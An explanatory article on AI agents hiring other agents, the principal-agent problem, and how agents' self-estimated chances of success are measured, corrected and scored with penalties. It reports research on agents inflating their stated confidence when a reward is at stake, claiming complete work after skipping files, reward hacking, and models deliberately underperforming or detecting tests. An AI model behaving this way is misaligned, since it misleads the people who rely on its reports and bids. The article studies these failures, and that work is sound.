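# Delegation and contracting among autonomous AI agents: supervising their pricing and risk decisions

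## How one AI agent comes to hire another

An AI agent is software that receives a goal and works out, while it runs, which steps to take towards it. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and connected to tools such as a web browser, a company database or a payment account. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, breaks an agent into a goal, a generator that produces courses of action at run time, a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, and an interface through which the agent observes and acts. The generator distinguishes agents from other automated software. Foster does not count a program that maintains a group of servers by applying corrections its developer wrote as an agent, even if it runs unattended for years, because the developer settled its responses in advance.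 He treats the distinction as a scale, with automated planners somewhere in the middle.

An agent delegates when it hands part of its job to a person or another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that the delegator (the party handing over the task) not only divides up the job but also passes on authority to act and responsibility for the result. Delegation becomes contracting when the delegator and the contractor (the party taking on the task) agree on what the contractor will deliver, by when, at what price, and what happens if it fails. Each agent acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation. Foster distinguishes capability from authority, since an agent may be technically able to send a payment but lack its principal's permission to send that particular payment.

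Suppose a retailer's agent manages imports and needs a customs declaration filed. In a fixed workflow, the retailer's developer chose, tested and connected a customs agent months ago, and the retailer's agent sends it every declaration without taking bids or negotiating. In an open market, the retailer's agent looks for a contractor when the shipment needs one, and it may well pick an agent that nobody at the retailer has tested, run by a company nobody there has heard of.

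Some cases fall in between. Tomašev and colleagues write that an agent can do the task itself, use a sub-agent with known abilities, return to an outside agent that has earned some trust, or try a new one, and that each option has its own cost and level of confidence. They describe delegation in current multi-agent systems as "hard-coded and highly constrained", which puts most of it at the fixed end.

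### The Contract Net Protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the classic procedure by which one program hires another. Smith designed it for networks of computers ("nodes") that share the work on one large problem. His example is a simulated network of sensors and processors, spread over a wide area, that maps vehicle traffic. A node with a task to give away acts as manager, and the node that carries it out acts as contractor. The roles are temporary, and a node can manage one task while it is a contractor on another.

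The manager starts by broadcasting an announcement with four slots: a short task description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information to include in a bid, and a deadline. In Smith's example, node 25 needs signal data, so it asks for bidders that have a sensor and are in a certain area, and it requests each bidder's position and the name and type of its sensors. Each eligible node ranks the announcement against the others it has received, here by distance to the manager, and bids on the best one when it is free. Node 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors.

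The manager ranks bids as they arrive and can award the contract as soon as one is good enough. If the deadline passes with no acceptable bid, it can announce the task again. Node 25 awards the contract to node 42 and specifies which two of the three sensors to use. The contractor can send interim reports during the work, and it sends the results in a final report when the job is done. A contractor may also split its task and announce the parts itself, becoming the manager of those subcontracts. Repeated subcontracting produces a delegation chain, in which each contractor passes part of its task to another. A manager can end a contract early, which also ends any subcontracts under it.

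Smith made bids in this scheme binding to save messages, since each refusal of an award would take at least one more. He accepted that a node with several outstanding bids could win several contracts at once and have to queue them.

Node 42's bid includes neither a price nor an estimate of its chance of success, and node 25 accepts the list of sensors without checking it. That was reasonable in 1980, because all the nodes served one system and none could gain by overstating its equipment. Once contractors have separate owners, an owner can profit by having its agent bid on everything and carry out only the best-paid jobs. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser addressed this problem with a penalty, fixed in advance, that a contractor pays if it backs out. This did not solve the larger problem that the bid itself may be wrong.

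### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Economists call the larger difficulty the principal-agent problem. It arises when someone gives a task to another party, such as a lawyer, builder or employee, who has their own interests and information that the first person lacks. "Agent" in this older usage means any such party, software or not.

Adverse selection can arise before the contract, when the buyer cannot see quality. If careful and careless customs contractors look alike, buyers will pay only what an average contractor is worth. The careful ones, who usually have higher costs, find that price too low and leave, which lowers the average quality. Moral hazard can arise after the contract is signed, when the buyer cannot see effort. A contractor that has won the job can skip the second check of the tariff code, and the retailer sees only that a declaration was filed.

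Adverse selection applies to AI agents almost unchanged. The quality of a contractor agent depends on its underlying model, its instructions and its tools, and its owner can change any of them overnight while keeping the agent's name. In the textbook case, the seller knows its own quality and hides it. An AI agent may instead overstate its chances of success because it estimates them badly, and experiments on self-estimates find that this is common. The delegator loses the same amount either way, but a penalty for false claims only helps if the agent or its owner could have produced a better estimate.

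Moral hazard also arises with AI agents. Software does not get tired or bored, but running it costs money, so an owner can save by switching to a cheaper model or cutting out checks, which does the same damage as a lazy employee. Moral hazard can also arise without any human motive. Tomašev and colleagues point to reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole to score well on the measure of success without achieving its purpose. For instance, a customs agent could fill in whatever values get the form past the automatic validator. The researchers doubt that most current agents have hidden agendas, but they cite experiments in which leading models deliberately underperformed on tests or detected that they were being tested, and they expect the situation to change once agents act for many owners with unknown objectives.

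In some respects a software contractor is easier to deal with than a human one. Before hiring it, a delegator could test it on fifty old customs declarations with known answers, which a human broker would refuse to do. The delegator could also demand a complete log of the work, though the contractor's owner might not provide it. Reputation probably disciplines software contractors less than it does people, because the owner of an agent with a bad reputation can register it again under a new name.

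The problem also occurs twice in every hire, because the retailer has to worry about both its own agent's choices and the contractor that agent chose.

### DeepMind's framework for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, is the fullest attempt so far to design around these problems, though it contains no experiments. Tomašev and colleagues argue that today's delegation runs on fixed rules of thumb that would fail among strangers, and they set five requirements for a replacement. A delegator should continuously assess its contractors, including their current load, budget and subcontractors. It should be able to switch contractors mid-task. Records should be good enough to tell incompetence from malice. The market should work at the scale of the web. The whole system should withstand failures that spread, for example because most contractors depend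 on the same model.

The delegator first splits the job until every piece has a result that someone can verify. It then posts the pieces to a market hub, where agents or people bid. The winning bid becomes a contract that pairs each performance requirement with a method of checking it and a penalty for breach. The contract also compensates the contractor if the delegator cancels. The parties agree in advance how the delegator will monitor the work, and the delegator pays after the work is verified. This procedure isn't used for small, predictable jobs, because negotiation and checking would cost more than the job is worth.

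The framework lists eleven properties that affect how much of this machinery a task needs: complexity, criticality (how much harm a failure would do), uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background information, often private, the contractor has to see) and subjectivity.

The two properties of a task that matter most in delegation are verifiability and reversibility. Verifiability is how easy and inexpensive it is to check the result. A delegator can accept a mathematical proof or code with a good test suite from almost anyone, because it can check the work itself. Open-ended research is harder to check, so the delegator needs either a contractor it has reason to trust or expensive human review. Reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. A contractor can redraft an unsent email, but it cannot recall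 a completed trade and often cannot restore a deleted database. Tomašev and colleagues base the response to failure on reversibility: the system may automatically hand a failed reversible task to another contractor, but it must stop the work or bring in a human when a task that is both irreversible and critical fails.

The customs declaration is hard to verify and hard to reverse. Software can immediately confirm that every field is filled in and the sums are correct, but a wrong tariff code may not be discovered until an official inspects the shipment, when the declaration has already had its effects.

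### How much agents hire each other today

Some of the protocols that agents need to hire each other already exist. Google's A2A lets agents publish cards listing their abilities and pass tasks to each other. Google's AP2 records a mandate, a signed limit on what an agent may spend. According to Tomašev and colleagues, A2A accepts a task as complete once the contractor marks it complete, and offers no structured way to negotiate scope, cost or liability beforehand. AP2 cannot hold back a payment until the work passes a check. To fill part of the gap, Tomašev and colleagues sketch a standard bid message with a price, a duration, a privacy guarantee, a small bond and an expiry date. It has no field for the chance of success, although their own account of delegation has the delegator collect success rates before deciding.

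The best data on actual use concern x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service in a stablecoin, a digital token with a value tied to the dollar. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a public blockchain, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each on average. About 21% of them were fictitious, mostly wallets paying themselves, and another 64% stayed inside clusters of linked wallets. Some of the payments between linked wallets could be a platform's legitimate bookkeeping, so the study gives only a range for the value of independent trade. It was at least $187,861, the amount that reached services that could be identified, and at most $20.3 million, the amount that was not provably manufactured.

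Even the genuine payments were mostly for data, access to software and computing time, which is closer to paying for a metered service than to hiring a contractor. Money flowed from many wallets to a few hubs. A chain of paid delegation should show money passing through an intermediary that then pays someone else, but Ling and colleagues found almost none of this. Their data would not include hiring that firms settle privately or by card.

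ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents in public directories on blockchains so that strangers can find and rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had drawn more than 170,000 registrations on three chains by 13 May 2026. Only 3%, 4% or 15% of registrations, depending on the chain, had a valid file with an address where a customer could reach a service. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it.

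New marketplaces keep opening. On 30 June, Ramesh (2026) reported one in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, with automatic small payments and lasting reputations. Its launch shows that there is supply but is little evidence of demand. Researchers also build their own markets. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) had 12 configurations of AI models each work through 80 payment tasks, paying real stablecoin to simulated sellers that shared one wallet.

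Delegation inside fixed workflows is ordinary engineering practice, and agents make some small purchases, but hiring strangers on an open market remains largely a proposal. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast agent economy to arise by accident unless people design it deliberately. In one of their scenarios, a robot pays a second robot to run an errand nearby, and the second pays an online agent to tell it whether the price is fair. They may be right about the direction, but public payment records up to June 2026 do not yet show such an economy emerging.

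### The customs declaration in numbers

In a hypothetical open-market case, two contractors bid to complete the declaration. An attempt costs a contractor $2, and a wrong filing causes a $10 loss.

| | True chance of success | Stated chance of success | Expected loss on the stated figure | Expected loss in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 60% | 90% | $1 | $4 |
| Bidder 2 | 80% | 80% | $2 | $2 |

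The expected loss is the chance of failure multiplied by $10. A retailer's agent that relies on the stated figures prefers Bidder 1 and takes on twice the expected loss. A single filing will probably not expose the mistake, because Bidder 1 succeeds more often than it fails.

Bidder 2's estimates are well calibrated because about 80% of the jobs to which it gives 80% succeed. Bidder 1 is 30 points too confident. A delegator also needs discrimination, which is the ability to separate the jobs that will succeed from the jobs that will fail. If Bidder 2 states 80% for every declaration, its estimates are right on average but don't help the delegator identify the one in five that will go wrong. An agent can also discriminate without being calibrated. A contractor that stated 60% before every success and 50% before every failure would discriminate perfectly, but its percentages would be badly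 off. Calibration matters most for setting a price, and discrimination for deciding which declarations should go to a human instead.

A supervisor can step in at four points in this job. The first is the estimate, because Bidder 1's 90% affects every later step and the retailer's agent has only the bidder's word for it. Second, each bidder sets a price based on the $2 cost and its own chance of failure, so an honest mistake in the estimate can produce a misleadingly low offer. Third, the retailer's agent chooses a bidder by weighing that price against a risk it cannot observe. Fourth, the agent commits to the deal. Until then, the retailer can walk away without owing anything. Afterwards, it may owe money to a company it has never heard of, though parts of the law on this are unsettled, and the $10 loss falls on the retailer unless the contract, an escrow account or an insurer shifts it to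 someone else.

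## How agents estimate their own chance of failure

Bidder 1 most likely gave its 90% figure because someone added a request for a probability to its instructions. The language model writes that number the same way it writes any other text, and it has no record of the agent's past jobs unless someone supplies one. An owner could also inflate the figure on purpose, but the experiments below concern unintentional errors.

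A delegator can ask an agent to estimate its chance of failure before, during or after the work. Only an estimate made before the work can go into a bid. One made during the work can help decide whether to stop, and one made afterwards can help decide whether to accept the result or send it to a human. Later estimates are mostly no better than earlier ones, even though they draw on more information.

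At any stage, a success probability applies to one agent facing one particular check. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that this probability measures difficulty relative to the agent and the grader. An AI agent that files customs forms may have an 80% chance of getting a form past the automatic validator but a much lower chance of satisfying an inspector.

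### Scoring an estimate

The simplest measure of calibration is overconfidence, the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in this measure, so researchers also use expected calibration error. They sort the estimates into bands, such as 70% to 80%, measure the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. A calibration error of 0.42 means this weighted average gap is 42 percentage points.

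The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen job that succeeded had a higher estimated chance of success than a randomly chosen job that failed, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

An agent that always estimates an 80% chance of success ties every pair of a success and a failure, so its AUROC is 0.5, while one that estimates 60% before every success and 50% before every failure has an AUROC of 1. Only the order of the estimates matters, so subtracting 30 percentage points from all of them would leave AUROC unchanged. An AUROC of 0.6, typical of the results below, means about four pairs in ten are in the wrong order.

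### Contracts with a penalty for failure

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task in one attempt, and separately had it try. They turned off hidden step-by-step reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate.

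Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the instructions warned that a wrong prediction of success would lead to a very costly mistake. Most models ranked the tasks better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell and AUROC, which measures this ranking ability, tended to rise with general ability. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, though several still ranked tasks better than most Claude models.

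The second experiment comes closest to contracting. Each model received nine offers in a row, each for one programming task. A correct solution earned $1, and a wrong one lost $1. For each offer, the model had to state its chance of success and accept or decline. After each accepted job, it was told the result and its running profit, and it could see the whole history when considering the next offer.

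Barkan and colleagues built the offers so that half were solvable. They collected 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable offers, filling each place with a random task of the right kind. An agent that accepts or declines every offer earns nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. The design leaves out tasks that some models solve and others fail, which probably makes solvable and unsolvable offers easier to tell apart than in ordinary work.

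A contractor that cares only about average profit should accept when its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

*p* × gain > (1 − *p*) × loss.

With $1 at stake on each side, a bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 50%. If a model estimates that chance at 80% when it is really 50%, the expected profit is 60 cents by the model's estimate, but the bet actually makes nothing on average. The model's decision to take the bet follows correctly from its wrong estimate.

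Barkan and colleagues found that this was roughly what happened. At each level of accumulated profit, they found the cut-off that best separated accepted offers from declined ones, and nearly all decisions fell on the correct side of it. The models were somewhat risk-averse, meaning that their cut-offs were above 50%. The researchers concluded that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' estimates, but were poor because those estimates were too optimistic.

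The main evidence that the models decide rationally is their steady cut-offs, but it is a little weaker than it looks because each model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same short reply, which may have made the two more consistent. The researchers also derived a utility function for each model and noted that it rose with profit, as a rational agent's should. However, their formula produces a rising function from any cut-offs strictly between 0 and 100%, so this result doesn't show that the models are rational. Still, telling an agent to "accept only when success is likely" probably fixes nothing. The supervisor has to correct the agent's estimates or set a higher cut-off to allow for their errors.

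Some models did the second of these as failures accumulated. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth offer than on the first, but their AUROC improved only slightly. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. No model's average estimate fell to the true 50%.

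A contractor that overestimates its chance of success can earn more by lowering its estimates, even if it gets no better at telling which tasks it can solve. Suppose it receives 100 offers, of which it can solve 50, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts them all, it earns nothing. If it accepts only the 50 it rates highest, and 35 of those are solvable, it earns a net $20. It could already rank the tasks this well, but it could not profit from the ranking while its estimates were so high that it accepted nearly everything. If the ranking had been no better than chance, accepting fewer tasks would have earned it nothing on average.

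The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps to fix. The researchers allowed each of ten OpenAI and Claude models 70 tool calls (commands that the model runs on a computer) per task, and asked for a new estimate after every call. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUROC rose at first, because their estimates climbed quickly on the tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting level, as their estimates slowly climbed on the failing tasks too. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

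### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) reports on harder jobs, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines of code on average. One agent does the work, and a second agent built on the same model estimates the chance of success. Before the work, the second agent can read the code but cannot run or change it. During the work it sees the steps so far, and afterwards it sees the finished patch (the proposed code change).

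| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Stated before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Stated after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Stated after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The errors were mostly overestimates of the chance of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed jobs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful jobs were below 30%.

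For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the jobs slightly better than estimates made with the finished patch in view. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewing agent from how hard the task was. On one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and noted that it did not know the exact name of a required setting. The estimate rose to 82% with the patch in view, but the patch failed.

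But with only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Most of these ranges include 0.5, the value expected by chance, and neither model's change is statistically significant, so it is still unclear whether early estimates rank jobs better than late ones. The overconfidence, however, is far too large for sampling error to explain.

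The agents' average estimate of their chance of success fell during the work. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate, and GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%. These drops were a poor sign of trouble because the estimates fell almost equally on successful and failing runs, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successful ones. A supervisor who stopped every run in which the estimate dropped would have stopped 97% of Claude's runs, including most of the successful ones. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its estimates became better at distinguishing successful runs from failing ones as the work went on (its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64).

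The Claude Sonnet models in the SWE-bench Verified experiment had instead drifted towards more confidence. In that experiment the working agent rated itself, whereas here a second agent was told to watch it for signs of confusion. The direction of the drift may depend more on who gives the estimate and how the question is asked than on how the job is going.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing agent to look for problems before it gave a number. In one case, an agent doing an ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. An agent told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new information and put the chance at 25%, and the patch did fail. Across all tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

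For GPT-5.2-Codex, the extra spending did little to improve the estimates. The prompt lowered them by 11 points on successful jobs and 12 points on failed ones, so they barely distinguished the two any better. The other two models' estimates fell further on failed jobs than on successful ones, by 16 points against 8 for Claude and 18 against 5 for Gemini. A useful warning would show this pattern, but neither difference is statistically significant.

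A delegator cannot rely on agreement among several models. Before the work, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a job would succeed, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those agreements were correct. Since Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, nearly all of the agreements must have been predictions of success. With the bug-finding prompt, the three agreed on only 44% of jobs, and 38% of those agreements were correct. A bias toward their own work does not explain the models' optimism. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and the ratings were too high in every combination.

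### Correcting estimates with past results

If Bidder 1 has succeeded only 60% of the time when it stated a 90% chance of success, the retailer can read its 90% as 60%. This is called recalibration. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to past estimates and results, then uses the curve to correct new estimates. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished patches and reduced the calibration error to 0.01, much lower than with the bug-finding prompt, with almost no extra effort.

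That figure makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers do not mention testing the curve on tasks they had not used to fit it. Good calibration can also mean little. Someone who ignored the agent and wrote 35% next to every task would have had a calibration error of zero on the same 100 tasks. Platt scaling normally keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC is unchanged and the retailer is no better at telling which declarations will go wrong.

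Recalibration also needs a long enough record. If 12 of 20 past filings succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With 60 successes in 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. The record is no longer a reliable basis for estimates when the owner swaps the underlying model, or when the new jobs differ from the old ones, such as filings for industrial chemicals when the past filings were for T-shirts.

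Another approach is to show the agent its own record. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) added a short summary of past results to the prompts of six models, and the average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment could also see their results, but some did not use them.

Developers can also train a model on the results of its own attempts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for estimates that matched how its attempts turned out. In a simulated household, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained model's estimates separated the tasks it would fail from the rest as early as the first step. They were much worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task.

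Hathidara also found that a high AUROC from the middle of a job may reflect little more than how far the run has got. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, training raised AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85. A crude formula that ignored the agent's stated confidence, and used only how far the run had got and how much text the agent had written, scored between 0.79 and 0.86.

### Tests on newer models

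Tests on models released in 2026 mostly show the same pattern, though the strongest models do somewhat better. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they attempted tasks from two sets of command-line tasks, and ran each task 32 times to measure the true success rate. GLM-5.2, a large model with openly published weights, overstated its chances by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the other. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overstated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

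On one of the tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both stated 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it. A delegator comparing the two bids would have seen no difference in risk.

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. The same pattern may help explain why Fradkin and Krishnan found GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini underconfident on tasks that the models solved about 80% of the time. The estimates seem to change too little with difficulty, so they are too high on hard jobs and sometimes too low on easy ones. If so, subtracting a fixed number of points from every bid would be a poor correction.

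Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, tested mid-run estimates on 1,523 coding runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They showed each of six judging models the last three steps of a run and asked how likely it was to fail. They compared only moments at which the runs had spent similar amounts, so that how long a run had lasted would not affect the result. Five of the six judges had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66, including the two that were judging their own runs. Claude Opus 5 did better, with 0.75 on one benchmark and 0.70 on the other, but given pairs of one failing and one successful run, it would still put more than a quarter in the wrong order. The checks can also cost more than the runs. On one set of 425 runs, those by GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, while the runs would have cost $28.44 without monitoring.

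*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, long chains of programming jobs. The researchers did not ask the agents for probabilities, but they read a sample of the agents' final reports. When a report called a step complete and mentioned no shortcoming, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Treated as a yes-or-no estimate, such a report has an AUROC of about 0.6. A delegator can learn something from a clean report by Claude Opus 5.5, whose failure rate was 26% for steps reported this way and 43% for all steps. A delegator can learn hardly anything from one by Grok 4.7, whose rates were 82% and 86%.

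Most of this evidence comes from programming, where tests show whether a job succeeded. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, was also overconfident on all five agent benchmarks tried, including a simulated online shop. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) covers a simpler job, reading every file in a set. Across twelve models, agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The agents only had to report which files they had opened, not forecast whether they would succeed.

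### What a chance of success leaves out

Even an agent that estimates its chance of success perfectly also needs to know how much a failure would cost. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, both the gain and the loss were $1, so any chance above 50% was worth taking. If the loss were $10 and the gain still $1, the chance would have to be above about 91%. A contractor with an accurate estimate of 80% should therefore accept the first contract and refuse the second.

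The retailer usually knows better than the contractor what the shipment is worth and whether a factory will stand idle if customs holds the goods for a week. So it makes sense for the contractor to state the chance of failure and for the retailer to supply the cost. An agent that reports only "low risk" has combined the chance and the cost, and nobody can check either.

Using a single cost per failure is also too simple, because some failures cost much more than others. Suppose Bidder 2 handles 1,000 declarations and fails on 200, matching its estimated 80% success rate. If each failure costs $10, the average loss is $2 per declaration. If instead 199 failures cost $10 each and one, in which a flammable cargo is described as paint-free furniture, costs $20,000 in fines and storage, the average loss rises to about $22 per declaration, even though the bidder's estimate is still perfectly calibrated.

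Past results are little help in predicting a loss like that. If such a failure happens once in 1,000 filings, a contractor has about an 82% chance of completing 200 filings without one. The failure probably wouldn't appear in a benchmark of 100 tasks either. The retailer could ask the contractor for a separate estimate of the worst outcomes, but models that have trouble ranking everyday failures seem unlikely to do better with disasters. It may be safer to send filings for any flammable cargo to a human, regardless of the bidder's own estimate.

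Some of the damage may also fall on people outside the deal. Dock workers could be hurt by the mislabelled cargo, and the owners of nearby containers could lose their goods. Unless the law or a contract makes the retailer or the contractor pay, neither has a financial reason to count those losses. A job can also harm outsiders when it succeeds by the retailer's standards. For example, a contractor might find the right tariff code by pasting a supplier's confidential price list into a public website. Customs would accept the declaration and the filing would count towards the 80%, even though the supplier's prices had been exposed.

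## Who checks an agent's risk estimate, and how

Bidder 1 states a 90% chance of success when its true chance is 60%. Its owner may believe the 90% because they have never compared the agent's estimates with its results. Or the owner may know the true figure and quote 90% anyway, because the retailer's agent gives the job to whichever bidder states the higher chance.

Recalibration works well only on honest errors, which tend to recur. An owner who overstates for gain can react to the correction. If the retailer starts subtracting 30 points, the owner can state 99%, or report accurately on a hundred small filings and save the overstatement for a valuable one. With such an owner, the retailer has to make accuracy more profitable than overstatement, or bring in a risk auditor who tests the estimate against evidence that doesn't come from the contractor.

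The retailer may find it hard to tell which problem it has. One test is to ask for the same estimate twice, once when nothing depends on it and once when it decides who gets the job. An honest error should appear both times. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison on six agents, two each built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent had found documents for a web search, and a platform was going to use the two agents that stated the highest confidence. The study kept the documents and the agents' initial estimates fixed, then asked the agents for their confidence again. They stated confidence 22 percentage points higher on average when selection brought a reward than when it did not. Of the agents that had been below the cutoff, 95.8% now stated enough confidence to pass it.

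Nobody had told these agents to lie, so an agent can inflate a bid even when its owner intends no fraud. But the test needs many repetitions. Even with no reward at stake, the agents' second answers differed from their initial estimates by an average of 18.5 points, up or down, so a single pair of answers would reveal very little about any one bidder.

### A penalty that makes the true figure the best one

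In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring forecasts that gives forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believe. Let *q* be the stated chance of success, and let *y* be 1 if the job succeeds and 0 if it fails. The penalty is (*q* − *y*)². A contractor that states 90% has a penalty of 0.01 if the job succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected penalty is

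*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The contractor's statement doesn't affect the last term. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the contractor minimizes its average penalty by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were just the distance between *q* and *y*, a contractor with a true chance of 60% would have an expected penalty of 0.6 − 0.2*q*. This is lowest at *q* = 1, so the rule would reward the contractor for claiming certainty.

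To use the score in the customs example, the retailer has to convert it into money. Suppose the retailer pays a flat $5 fee, whether or not the filing is right, and an attempt costs the bidder $2. Bidder 1 then gains $3 by stating 90% and winning rather than stating 60% and losing. The overstatement adds 0.3², or 0.09, to its expected penalty. If the retailer checks every job, it must multiply the penalty by at least $33 to cancel the $3 gain. If it checks one job in ten, chosen at random, Bidder 1 pays the penalty a tenth as often, so the multiplier must be at least $333.

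Bidder 1 can win the job with a smaller lie than 90%. Bidder 2 states 80%, so stating 81% is enough, and that adds only 0.044 to the expected penalty. Even if every job is checked, deterring this lie takes a multiplier of $68. If Bidder 1's true chance were 79%, stating 81% would add only 0.0004, and the multiplier would have to be $7,500.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, in general, no finite multiplier on the penalty can deter every lie by a bidder just below the cutoff, because winning brings a fixed gain however small the lie, while the penalty shrinks with the square of the lie. In their experiment, a Brier score reduced the average inflation from 22 points to 7, but 51.6% of the agents below the cutoff still got over it. In another run with the same kind of score, the researchers showed the agents their rivals' figures and gave them a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every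 possible statement, and 75.3% crossed. Some of the restraint in the earlier run seems to have come from agents not working out how much they could gain by lying.

Some of the lies that get through do little harm. If a bidder with a 79% chance displaces one with 80%, the retailer's expected loss rises by 10 cents. But a low multiplier allows bigger lies, and if every bidder near the cutoff inflates its figure, the retailer's agent can no longer rely on the order of the bids.

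The size of the penalties is a more practical obstacle. At a multiplier of $333, a contractor that states 90%, fails and gets checked owes $270 on a job with a $5 fee. A small owner may not have the money, or may abandon the agent's name instead of paying. The retailer can instead pay each bidder a bonus of $33 × (1 − penalty), but an honest Bidder 1 then collects about $25 for a forecast. Charging every bidder a fixed entry fee would recover some of that money without changing which forecast is best for a bidder to state, but it would deter some bidders.

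### Scoring the bidder that lost

The $33 calculation also assumes that the retailer can score Bidder 1 after it honestly states 60% and loses. But Bidder 1 then files nothing, so there is no result to score. If the retailer scores only the winner, a bidder can escape the penalty by losing. An honest Bidder 2 would expect to pay $5.33 in penalties if it won, against a profit of $3 on the job, so it would do better to understate its chances or not bid.

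Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, solves part of this problem. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Paying the forecaster an ordinary score for accuracy may not stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain. Boutilier's remedy is to subtract from that payment whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision, so that the forecaster's total depends only on accuracy.

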